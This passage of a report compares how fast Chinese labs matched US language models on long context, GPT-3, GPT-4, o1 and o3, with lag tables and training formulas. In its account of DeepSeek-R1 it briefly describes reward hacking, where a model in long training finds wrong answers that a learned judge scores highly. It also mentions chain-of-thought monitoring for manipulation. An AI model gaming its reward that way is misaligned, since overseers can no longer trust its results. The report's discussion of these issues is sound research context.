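A product's character count can also be a poor guide to its model's context window. After Kimi's upgrade, Alibaba opened a free feature for documents of up to ten million characters, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's chatbot on course to catch Baidu's Ernie bot* (2024). A service can offer this without a long context window by searching the documents and giving the model only the relevant passages. Baichuan used search this way to increase the amount of text it could handle about 250-fold, according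 to KrASIA's *Baichuan says its new API can greatly reduce the cost*.

Firmer evidence came in January 2025, when Alibaba and MiniMax, a Shanghai start-up, both released million-token models with open weights and long technical reports.

Alibaba relied largely on published methods. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1M on texts of up to 262,144 tokens, then extended the context window to four times that length without further training. They combined YaRN's method of sharpening attention with *dual chunk attention*, which splits the text into chunks and renumbers the positions so that no distance between tokens exceeds those seen in training. Training on a text a quarter of the final length requires a sixteenth as many comparisons between tokens as training on a full-length text.

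The data also mattered, because ordinary documents seldom require a model to connect distant passages. The team therefore added artificial exercises, such as putting shuffled paragraphs back in order. As the training length increased from 32,768 to 262,144 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on a test with 128,000-token texts rose from 37.6% to 87.6%.

MiniMax changed attention itself. Ordinary attention multiplies two matrices, Q and K, to get a score for every pair of tokens, and then applies the scores to a third matrix, V. *Linear attention* leaves out the softmax step between the two multiplications, which allows a different order:

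(Q · Kᵀ) · V = Q · (Kᵀ · V)

The left side produces a table of n × n numbers, or a trillion numbers for a million tokens. The right side needs only a d × d table, where d is the width of one attention unit. In MiniMax's model d is 128, so the table has 16,384 numbers however long the text is. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes a model of 456 billion parameters that uses linear attention in seven of every eight layers and ordinary attention in the eighth. This cuts the attention work on very long texts about eightfold. Linear attention dates from 2016, but according to the company, nobody had used it in a commercial model of this size. MiniMax trained the model on texts of a million tokens and found that it could take in up to four million.

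Nothing public shows whether Google used either approach, so Alibaba and MiniMax may have matched its result with different methods. They published far more about their methods than Google had about its own.

Moonshot AI has since made million-token windows standard too. Its *Model Pricing*, from late 2026, lists 1,048,576 tokens for all K3 models and 262,144 for the older K2 series. These advertised lengths do not show how well K3 uses a million tokens. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, uses a hybrid form of linear attention, according to Cloudflare's *Kimi K3*.

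### Advertised length and usable length

Developers usually demonstrate long context with a *needle-in-a-haystack* test. They hide a sentence or a number in a long text and ask the model to find it. Gemini's 99% comes from such a test, and the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-1M found every hidden number in texts of up to a million tokens. The test is easy because the model only has to spot one item that doesn't belong.

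*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), from the chip company NVIDIA, is a harder set of 13 tasks. Some hide several needles among decoys. Others require the model to follow a chain of variables through the text, list the most frequent words, or answer a question when only one of many documents is relevant. The pass mark is 85.6%, the score of the small Llama 2 7B on texts of 4,000 tokens. A model's *effective length* is the longest text on which it passes.

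| Model | Advertised length | Effective length | Score at 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | Over 128,000 | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 81.2% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu AI) | 1 million | 64,000 | 83.1% |
| Yi-34B-200K (01.AI) | 200,000 | 32,000 | 77.3% |
| LWM-7B (Berkeley) | 1 million | Under 4,000 | 65.0% |

Yi-34B was nearly perfect on the simple needle test, but when it had to list common words in 128,000-token texts, it copied more than 80% of its output from the worked example at the start. The Ring Attention team released LWM in the same month that Google released Gemini 1.5. The team's public method was enough to train a small model with a million-token context, but that model scored below the pass mark even on short texts. The public lacked Google's method for making a million-token model perform well.

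RULER's tasks are artificial, and Hsieh and colleagues advise against preferring it to more realistic tests. Gemini's scores on it are also uncertain. In *Jamba-1.5* (2024), the Israeli company AI21 Labs could not reproduce them because Gemini often refused or failed to answer, perhaps because of an update.

Hsieh and colleagues stopped at 128,000 tokens, but MiniMax ran RULER's tasks up to a million. At that length, its model scored 91.0% and a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 85.0%. MiniMax's model therefore met RULER's pass mark for using a million tokens, and Gemini fell just short of it. But refusals may have lowered Gemini's score, and MiniMax was testing its own product.

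Gemini did better than MiniMax's model at translating into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, using a grammar book supplied in the prompt. Google had featured this task in its announcement. In MiniMax's tests, Gemini scored 57.9 and MiniMax's model scored 51.6. Without the book, they scored 16.8 and 6.0, so MiniMax's model improved more with it.

### How the threshold changes the lag

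| Matching threshold | US model | First Chinese match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertises at least 100,000 tokens | Claude, May 2023 | Kimi, October 2023 | 5 months |
| Equal RULER score at 128,000 tokens | GPT-4 with a 128,000-token window, November 2023 | GLM-4-9B, June 2024 | 7 months |
| Advertises at least a million tokens, with limited access | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Kimi trial, March 2024 | 1 month |
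| Equal RULER score at a million tokens | Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | MiniMax-01, January 2025 | 11 months |

The stricter threshold adds ten months to the million-token lag. MiniMax's RULER comparison included no other Chinese model, so an earlier one could have matched Gemini. GLM-4-9B probably didn't, because it scored 83.1% at 128,000 tokens, already below Gemini's 85.0% at a million, and scores fall as texts get longer.

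Chinese labs matched the advertised length of the unexplained million-token window in one month, compared with five months for the 100,000-token window. Matching measured performance took them 11 months for the million-token window and seven for the 100,000-token one. Part of the six-month gap between Kimi (five months) and MiniMax (11 months) comes from judging Kimi by a looser threshold, advertised length, and MiniMax by a stricter one, measured performance, so the gap can't all be attributed to Google's secrecy.

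The four-month difference in measured performance is the better comparison, and it is consistent with a modest benefit from withholding the method. But it rests on one pair of models at each length, and the extra computation and engineering that longer texts require could explain it just as well. A text of a million tokens needs about 64 times as many attention comparisons as one of 128,000. Meta extended LLaMA to 32,768 tokens with 1,000 training steps on 128 GPUs, whereas MiniMax had to redesign its training software and chose the size of its model so that a single eight-GPU machine could process a million tokens. A Chinese lab would have had to do much of that work even if it had Google's full method.

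## GPT-3 and GPT-4: one lab before and after it stopped publishing

OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in May 2020, but in March 2023 it disclosed almost nothing about how it had built GPT-4. Because OpenAI built both models, comparing them rules out differences between originating labs, which the earlier cases could not do. Whether the GPT-4 lag was longer still depends on how the GPT-3 lag is measured. Chinese developers took 14 months to draw level with GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with 11 months to build a model larger than GPT-3 and 26 months to beat GPT-3 on a standard test.

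### What OpenAI published in 2020 and withheld in 2023

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presented GPT-3 as a much larger version of OpenAI's GPT-2, with few changes to the design. Its main finding was that a large enough model could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, without further training. The paper also gave rivals most of the model's specification.

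| | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | GPT-4 report, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | Withheld |
| Architecture | 96 layers, each 12,288 numbers wide, with 96 attention units | "Transformer-style" |
| Data | Five sources, with the size and share of each | Public and licensed data |
| Length of training | 300 billion tokens | Withheld |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ operations | Withheld |
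| Learning settings | Batch size, learning rate and its schedule | Withheld |
| Hardware | NVIDIA V100 GPUs in a Microsoft cluster | Withheld |
| Code and weights | Withheld | Withheld |

The compute figure follows from two others in the table:

training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 174.6 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.14 × 10²³

For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes four more operations, for a total of six (FLOP) per parameter per token. With this formula, a rival could estimate the cost of training a copy before buying any chips.

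Brown and colleagues also explained how they prepared the data. They started with 45 terabytes of compressed web text and trained a small program to recognise pages that resembled carefully chosen collections. Filtering left 570 gigabytes. They then sampled the better sources more often, so the model saw Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web text. But the paper describes two of the sources only as "internet-based books corpora", and OpenAI didn't release the software that split the model across many GPUs.

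OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites "the competitive landscape" and "the safety implications of large-scale models" as reasons for withholding the same details. OpenAI said it planned to share more with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness. It named one stage of the training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, an already public technique that adjusts a model towards answers people prefer.

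Rivals still learned a good deal from the report. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, while the best language model from another developer had scored 70.7% under similar conditions. OpenAI also said it had predicted the model's final error (L) from the amount of training compute (C), with a curve of the form

L(C) = a·Cᵇ + c

OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final loss by fitting a curve to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. A competitor deciding whether to pay for a very large run therefore knew that the result would be good and that small experiments could forecast at least part of it.

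### How rivals caught up with GPT-3

The fullest study of this is *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which Ben Cottier wrote for the research organisation Rethink Priorities in late 2022. It presents case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Cottier estimated when each developer produced its model, how much compute and money the training took, how many people worked on it, and how it compared with GPT-3. Cottier counted a model as "GPT-3-like" if it was dense, predicted text one token at a time, and used at least 10²³ operations in training. A replication had to copy the architecture, be trained from scratch, and come within 2% of the original on the same benchmarks.

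Cottier found that DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta completed the first successful deliberate replication, OPT-175B, after 23 months. The two figures are not comparable, because the seven months run to the month DeepMind produced Gopher. DeepMind announced the model in December 2021, 18 months after the GPT-3 paper. Lags for Chinese models run to the public date, so 18 months is the fairer comparison.

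The main obstacle to matching GPT-3 was compute. Rethink Priorities put the cost of GPT-3's final training run at $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million, and the total with failed attempts and experiments at $49 million. Two years later, Meta's final run cost about $1.7 million, partly because newer GPUs were up to six times as efficient. The second obstacle was expertise, because a team needed at least two years of combined experience training models with billions of parameters.

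Cottier did not consider data or algorithmic insights significant obstacles, partly because most of the insights had become public. This ranking shows what held rivals back once they had learned from the paper what to build, so it can't show that secrecy would have made no difference.

*Hyperparameters* are the settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each step changes the model. Finding good values takes trial runs. Cottier also estimated that publishing all the hyperparameters saves a replicator 8% of its total compute (with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%), or about $440,000 for a copy of GPT-3.

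The saving can be converted into time. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a saving of share s is worth

months gained = 8 × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

An 8% saving is worth about one month of general progress, and a 20% saving only two and a half months. GPT-4's developers withheld much more than hyperparameters, so these figures are a lower bound on the value of a full paper.

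Missing code and data also slow rivals down. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, tried to replicate GPT-3 and got as far as a 20-billion-parameter model. Cottier guessed that OpenAI's training code would have saved the group two months and that the lack of ready-made data delayed it by four weeks. The code would have saved Meta, which had more experienced engineers, only two weeks. Large Chinese companies probably resembled Meta more than EleutherAI in this respect.

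DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were useful and that making them larger would predictably improve them. Publicity about GPT-3 was the strongest accelerator in the study, and it grew most when people began posting what they had done with OpenAI's service, some time after the paper came out. Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both labs by six months, with an interval of one to 18 months. Without the papers on GPT-3 and on how performance scales, someone else would have made either discovery after an estimated six months, with the same interval.

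These are one researcher's judgments, and the intervals are wide. But if they are roughly right, the demonstration was more useful to a capable rival than the settings and code. OpenAI repeated the demonstration with GPT-4, which it could hardly have avoided while selling access to the model.

### Chinese models after GPT-3

In April 2021, 11 months after the GPT-3 paper, *PanGu-α* introduced a family of Chinese language models of the same kind. The largest had 200 billion parameters, 25 billion more than GPT-3. The developers, including Huawei and the state-backed Peng Cheng Laboratory, trained the models with Huawei's MindSpore software, so they did not depend on OpenAI's unreleased tools. The first entry in the paper's reference list is the GPT-3 paper by Brown and colleagues.

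As with WuDao 2.0, parameter count is a weak test of whether a model matched GPT-3. Cottier listed nine models from other developers that qualified as GPT-3-like before OPT-175B appeared. Two were Chinese, Inspur's Yuan 1.0 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, but PanGu-α was not on the list. It was dense and predicted text in the same way as GPT-3, so it was evidently left out because its training used fewer than 10²³ operations. By the formula above, a model with 200 billion parameters passes that mark after 83 billion tokens, so PanGu-α must have trained on fewer than that, while GPT-3 trained on 300 billion.

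GLM-130B was a firmer match, scoring higher than GPT-3 on MMLU. Its developers made it public in August 2022, 26 months after the GPT-3 paper in late May 2020. Rethink Priorities judged it "probably better than GPT-3". Yuan 1.0 or ERNIE 3.0 Titan may have reached GPT-3's quality earlier, especially in Chinese, so 26 months is an upper estimate. Even so, a detailed paper evidently did not lead to a quick match. Few Chinese groups had both the compute and a strong reason to use it for a general-purpose English-language model before ChatGPT made the commercial value of such models obvious at the end of 2022.

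### Which Chinese model first matched GPT-4

Epoch AI dates the first Chinese match to May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release on 14 March 2023. It doesn't name the model in its text, but the model appears from its table to be DeepSeek-V2, released on 7 May. In the edition of the index from around the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125.5 and the original GPT-4 scored 125.8, so DeepSeek-V2 counts as a match only under the rule that scores within one point are equal. The first Chinese model to score higher than GPT-4 was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, which scored 129.3. The lag is 18 months if a match requires a higher score.

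Neither date is exact. The uncertainty range for GPT-4's score runs from 118.6 to 130.4, and the range for DeepSeek-V2 is nearly as wide. Some candidates also have no score, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, which came out in February 2024. If it was as good as GPT-4, the lag was 11 months. The best earlier Chinese model with a score, Yi-34B from November 2023, scored more than eight points below GPT-4.

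Chinese developers had claimed to match GPT-4 well before that. In October 2023, seven months after GPT-4's release, Baidu's chief executive Robin Li said the company's Ernie 4.0 was not inferior to it. That same month, Baichuan announced a context window six times as long as the largest in the original GPT-4. A speech at a product launch is weak evidence of equality, and a long context window is little evidence of reasoning ability or knowledge. A single test can also make the lag look longer. On MMLU, DeepSeek-V2's 78.5% was still eight points below the score OpenAI had reported for GPT-4.

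OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 is seven months longer if measured from the end of training instead of the release. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and that it spent the time until release testing and adjusting the model. This later work does not seem to have created the main abilities, because the model did equally well on multiple-choice exams before and after the training on human preferences. OpenAI was therefore ahead of every Chinese lab for about 21 months, although rivals had nothing to react to for the first seven. Cottier estimated that OpenAI also held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months.

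| Start | End and threshold | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | PanGu-α, April 2021: more parameters | 11 months |
| GPT-3 paper, late May 2020 | GLM-130B, August 2022: higher MMLU score | 26 months |
| GPT-4 release, March 2023 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024: within one ECI point | 14 months |
| GPT-4 release, March 2023 | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024: higher ECI score | 18 months |
| GPT-4 finishes training, August 2022 | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024: within one ECI point | 21 months |

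GPT-3 has no score on the index, so the same threshold can't be used for both models. On tests of ability, GPT-3, the published model, took longer to match than GPT-4. Comparing PanGu-α's 11 months with DeepSeek-V2's 14 would suggest that secrecy causes a slight delay, but the first figure comes from a test of size and the second from a test of ability.

### Could compute alone explain the 14 months?

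Much besides disclosure changed between the two models. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, about 67 times as many as GPT-3. In October 2022, two months after GPT-4 had finished training, the US government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Both changes would lengthen the time Chinese labs took to match GPT-4, but those labs had also become larger and more skilled, which would shorten it.

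A rough calculation shows how much the compute gap could explain. Suppose the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level halved every eight months after August 2022, in line with the long-run trend that the RAND study cites. After t months, a follower would need

compute needed = 2.1 × 10²⁵ / 2^(t/8)

The next table compares this with the largest Chinese training runs among the models in Epoch's table.

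| Date | Compute needed (10²⁴ operations) | Largest listed Chinese run (10²⁴ operations) |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 5.7 | 0.8 (DeepSeek LLM 67B) |
| February 2024 | 4.4 | 1.3 (Qwen1.5-72B) |
| June 2024 | 3.1 | 3.0 (Qwen2-72B) |
| September 2024 | 2.4 | 7.8 (Qwen2.5-72B) |

The two columns meet in about June 2024, 15 months after GPT-4's release. Qwen2-72B, which came out that month, scored 125.3, half a point below GPT-4. If the halving time was 12 months instead of eight, the columns would meet in September 2024, after 18 months. The calculation assumes that Chinese labs knew everything in general circulation and that GPT-4 used no secret techniques. It still predicts a lag at least as long as the actual 14 months, so secrecy isn't needed to explain the lag.

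But other models in the table fit the calculation badly. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 using 1.0 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of what the trend implies for May 2024. Falcon-180B, from the United Arab Emirates, used nearly four times as much training compute as DeepSeek-V2 but scored only 111 in September 2023. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used almost twice as much as GPT-4, came out 16 months later, and scored just two points higher. Know-how clearly mattered as well as compute, and GPT-4's developers may have had some that was not yet public. The estimate of GPT-4's own compute is also uncertain, because OpenAI withheld the figure. If the true figure was half the estimate, the trend would imply a match up to eight months earlier, and secrecy could have caused some of the delay.

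OpenAI's US competitors are a useful comparison because they also lacked GPT-4's method but could buy any chip they could afford. On the same index, Anthropic matched GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024, after almost 12 months. Later versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which went into preview in February 2024, scored well above GPT-4. The leading US rivals therefore needed 11 or 12 months and DeepSeek needed 14, so only two or three months of the Chinese lag were specific to China. The US rivals shared the rest of the lag, which could reflect either the missing method or the time it takes to assemble the chips and people for a training run of that size.

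## o1: a hidden training recipe matched within months

OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. It disclosed that the training relied mainly on reinforcement learning but withheld the rest of the recipe. DeepSeek showed a comparable model 69 days later and released a stronger one, R1, 130 days after the announcement, whereas Chinese labs had needed 14 months to match GPT-4. But o1 was far cheaper to imitate than GPT-4, and on the Epoch Capabilities Index no Chinese model matched the full version of o1 until the middle of 2025.

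### What OpenAI showed and what it hid

Language models do better on hard problems if they work through them in steps, writing out a *chain of thought* before they answer. OpenAI said in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it had trained o1 to use its chain of thought well through large-scale *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error in which a model is rewarded for good results and becomes more likely to repeat what led to them. According to the company, this training taught o1 to split hard steps into simpler ones, correct its mistakes and change its approach when the first one failed.

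The announcement included two graphs of o1's accuracy on AIME, a demanding US mathematics exam for high-school students. Accuracy rose as OpenAI spent more compute on training, and also as the model spent more compute on thinking about each question. Both graphs plotted compute on a logarithmic scale, so each gain required multiplying the compute. OpenAI also published several complete chains of thought from o1-preview, an early version that customers could use the same day. On a single attempt at the 2024 exam, o1-preview solved 44.6% of the problems and the unreleased full model 74.4%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's previous flagship.

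OpenAI did not publish o1's algorithm, training problems, reward rule or size. It also hid the raw chains of thought from users, who saw only a model-written summary. It cited user experience, "competitive advantage" and safety monitoring as reasons for hiding them. On safety, OpenAI argued that developers can look for signs of manipulation in a chain of thought only if they have not trained the model to make it presentable, and it did not want to show users such unfiltered text.

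In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. Customers still paid for the hidden tokens. OpenAI described the method in outline and let outsiders see only part of the model's output.

### Why the sketch narrowed the search

In 2024, a lab that wanted a model to reason better could build a larger model, pay people to write out solutions, train a second model to grade each step, search a tree of possible next steps as chess programs do, or sample many answers and pick the most common one. OpenAI's announcement of o1 gave labs reason to try reinforcement learning on a single long chain of thought first. The printed samples also suggested this approach, since each was one continuous text with false starts and corrections.

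The graphs were also useful to labs deciding whether a larger reinforcement learning run was worth the money, since a small experiment may produce only a small gain. They showed that the gains continued at larger scale. OpenAI also said that the limits on scaling this method were very different from those on ordinary training, which was encouraging for labs with few chips. Willison noted further details in the developer documentation, which advised leaving room for about 25,000 reasoning tokens and capped output at 32,768 tokens for o1-preview and 65,536 for the smaller o1-mini. DeepSeek later used the same two limits in training, though both are powers of two and common choices.

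The sketch still left rivals with substantial work. DeepSeek tried both step-by-step grading and tree search before giving up on them. But rivals had also started before September 2024. In February of that year, DeepSeek had published the reinforcement-learning algorithm it would use for R1. Reuters had reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q* ("Q-star") that could solve school-level mathematics problems, and later press reports connected Q* with the work that became o1. Competitors therefore had a rumour to act on ten months before o1 was released.

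### Five Chinese models in ten weeks

Moonshot AI responded first, with the mathematics model k0-math on 16 November 2024. DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview followed on 20 November and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview on 28 November. DeepSeek let anyone try its model in a chatbot and, unlike OpenAI, displayed the whole chain of thought. R1-Lite-Preview was better than o1-preview at competition mathematics, about as good at programming and weaker at most other things.

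On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 and Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, each with a technical report. The next table compares OpenAI's September figures with scores DeepSeek later published for QwQ and R1. GPQA Diamond is the set of hard science questions that CAISI also used, and MATH is an older set of competition problems.

| Test (single attempt) | o1-preview | o1, as of September 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | R1 |
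|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 74.4% | 50.0% | 79.8% |
| MATH | 85.5% | 94.8% | 90.6% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 73.3% | 77.3% | 54.5% | 71.5% |

QwQ caught up with o1-preview in mathematics after 77 days but was 19 points behind in science. R1 passed even the full o1's September scores in mathematics but was still slightly below o1-preview on GPQA Diamond. Chinese labs matched OpenAI in mathematics, the skill OpenAI had featured most prominently and the easiest to check automatically, well before they matched it in the other skills.

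Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 scored 77.5% on AIME. Its report, like DeepSeek's, described reinforcement learning on long chains of thought without tree search or step-by-step grading. The two reports came out on the same day, so neither lab could have learned its recipe from the other's report. This is good evidence that a capable lab could develop a working method from OpenAI's sketch and the public literature.

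### How DeepSeek trained R1

*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. The first, R1-Zero, learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions.

Training repeated the same few steps. The model received a question in mathematics, programming or logic and wrote 16 answers to it. A program then gave each answer a reward:

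reward = accuracy + format

The accuracy part depends on whether the final answer is right. The program checks mathematical results against known answers and runs code on test cases. The format part depends on whether the model put its reasoning between the required markers. DeepSeek avoided using another neural network as the judge because a model in long training tends to find incorrect answers that such a judge scores highly, a problem known as *reward hacking*.

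*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), the algorithm from February 2024, then compares each answer with the others in its group. If rᵢ is the reward for answer i, the answer's *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0. (The format reward cancels out if all 16 have the right format.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. If only one answer were correct, its advantage would be 3.87, so a rare success counts for more. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so useful training questions are ones the model can solve some of the time.

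The model's parameters then change so as to increase

average over the group of min(ρᵢ · Aᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aᵢ) − β · D

Here ρᵢ is the probability that the updated model would write answer i, divided by the model's probability of writing it when the answer was generated. Raising ρᵢ for answers with a positive advantage increases the total, as does lowering it for answers with a negative one. The clip function limits how far a single update can go. In R1's first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek set ε to 10, so the total stopped increasing once a correct answer had become 11 times as likely. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced every 400 steps. Its weight, β, was only 0.001.

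An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, usually about as large as the first, to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory the second network would need. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the September 2025 *Nature* version of the paper, DeepSeek reported that PPO did almost as well on a mathematics test after the team adjusted one setting. A rival therefore did not have to discover which algorithm OpenAI had used, because at least two public ones worked.

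Each training step used 32 questions and 512 answers. Over 10,400 steps, R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers, and its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and it began to check its work and try alternatives without having been given examples of this. The rewards depended only on the results. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the researcher Kambhampati explains that the model makes a batch of guesses and the correct ones earn the reward. The reasoning that led to them then becomes more common.

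R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 from the same base model in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable, conversational examples of reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning again, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, which included writing and other general tasks.
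4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning, in which learned judges of helpfulness and safety supplemented the fixed rules.

R1's score on the AIME mathematics test was 59.0% after the first of four training stages, then 74.0%, 78.1% and finally 79.8%, only two points above R1-Zero's. The stages mainly made the model more pleasant to use. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers, R1 scored 87.6% and R1-Zero 24.7%.

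R1 was cheap to train by the standards of the field. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, training it cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The method needed a good base model, however. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of seven and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers got longer. The method worked on models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. By late 2024 several Chinese labs had already paid for models that large, so matching o1-preview required a comparatively small addition to what they had, whereas matching GPT-4 had required them to raise the compute for a whole new training run.

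### Two months or ten

R1's reputation for matching o1 rests largely on AIME 2024, where R1 scored 79.8% and the December version of o1 scored 79.2%. That difference is less than a tenth of a problem on a 15-question exam. The questions and solutions had also been online for months and may have been in R1's training data. DeepSeek therefore tested both models on a 2025 exam that was newer than R1. R1 solved 11.3 of the 15 problems on average, and o1 solved 12.0. On another recent competition, AMC 12, R1 scored slightly higher, with 143.7 points out of 150 to o1's 141.0. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but its own model scored lower on one of them, and the results support the claim that the two models are nearly equal in school mathematics.

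The broader index gives a different result. Epoch AI revises all its scores from time to time, so only scores from the same edition can be compared. The scores here are from its 1 September 2026 data.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | 135.8 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024, for developers | 142.7 |
| R1 | 20 January 2025 | 139.7 |
| R1, updated version | 28 May 2025 | 142.0 |
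| Qwen3-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 25 July 2025 | 144.8 |

R1 was well above o1-preview and three points below the full o1. The 90% ranges for R1 (137.3 to 140.8) and o1 (140.9 to 143.7) do not quite overlap. The gap was also three points in the Epoch AI edition from around the end of 2025, so the choice of edition does not explain it. R1's weaknesses probably contributed to the gap. According to Guo and colleagues, R1 could not use tools such as search engines, was poor at producing structured output, and had received little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run.

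The lag therefore depends on which version of o1 counts as the target and how a follower has to match it.

| Matching threshold | First Chinese match | From the September 2024 announcement | From developer access to the full o1, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher AIME 2024 score than o1-preview | R1-Lite-Preview | 2.3 months (69 days) | – |
| Higher ECI score than o1-preview | R1 | 4.3 months (130 days) | – |
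| Higher AIME 2024 score than o1 | R1 | 4.3 months (130 days) | 1.1 months (34 days) |
| Within one ECI point of o1 | R1, May 2025 version | 8.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Higher ECI score than o1 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 10.4 months | 7.2 months |

The 8.5- and 10.4-month figures overstate how long Chinese labs took to catch up. They run from September to a match with the December version of o1, so they include three months before that version existed. OpenAI was still improving o1 during that time, and its AIME score rose from 74.4% to 79.2%. The 34-day figure is too short, because rivals had known since September what OpenAI was building. The more consistent figures are 4.3 months for o1-preview and 5.3 to 7.2 months for the full model. None of these is much above the usual seven-month gap between the two countries, and most are below it.

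OpenAI's private lead was longer. R1-Lite-Preview came out almost exactly 12 months after the Q* report of 22 November 2023, and R1 came out 14 months after it. OpenAI may have had early results by the summer of 2023, which would add several months. But Q* as reported could only solve school-level problems, so it did not yet have the capability that R1 matched. The 14 months show how long a lab can be alone with a line of research while developing it into a product. For most of that time, OpenAI had published nothing about the project.

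Other US labs also lacked OpenAI's recipe, and DeepSeek initially did better than they did. R1 was the first model from any company other than OpenAI to score higher than o1-preview on the index. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking came out one day later and scored 136.2. But Anthropic caught up with the full o1 faster than DeepSeek did. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet came within a point of o1 on 24 February 2025, 2.3 months after developers got access, while DeepSeek needed 5.3 months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed o1 at the end of March, ending a lead that had lasted a little over three months, the second-longest on record after GPT-4's, according to Epoch AI.

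About three months of the Chinese lag behind the full o1 were therefore specific to Chinese labs. OpenAI hid the same things from Anthropic and Google, so its public silence is a poor explanation for those three months. Differences in compute or data are a better one. Secrecy might still have affected Chinese labs more, since researchers move between US companies and take knowledge with them. Anthropic also had five weeks to read DeepSeek's paper before releasing its own model.

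### When Chinese labs matched o3

OpenAI disclosed even less about the method behind o3, which it announced in December 2024 and opened to developers in April 2025. o3 scores 147.1 in the September 2026 edition of the index.

| Matching threshold | First Chinese match | From the announcement | From developer access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within one ECI point of o3 | Kimi K2 Thinking (146.1), 6 November 2025 | 10.5 months | 6.7 months |
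| Higher ECI score than o3 | Kimi K2.5 (148.2), 27 January 2026 | 13.2 months | 9.4 months |

Kimi K2 Thinking qualifies by only 0.05 points, so a small change in the scores could change the first row. In the edition from around the end of 2025, the same model was 1.7 points behind o3, and no Chinese model was close enough to count. In the May 2026 tables, the first match was DeepSeek-V3.2, in December. The date moved because Epoch AI recalculated the scores. Comparing o3's score from one edition with a Chinese model's score from another could give yet another result.

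By either threshold, o3 took longer to match than o1, even though DeepSeek had meanwhile published a complete method for training reasoning models. The reason may be that o3 needed more compute, which labs can't get from a published method. OpenAI said it had used about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1. xAI's result fits this explanation. It had one of the largest computing clusters in the world, and its Grok 4 came within a point of o3 on 9 July 2025, after 2.8 months. The first Chinese match came almost four months later.

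### Did R1 learn from OpenAI's outputs?

DeepSeek matched o1 so quickly that some people suspected it had distilled OpenAI's models. Media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI believed this. If they were right, the short lag would reflect training on OpenAI's outputs, and we could infer little from it about how easily a rival could rediscover the method.

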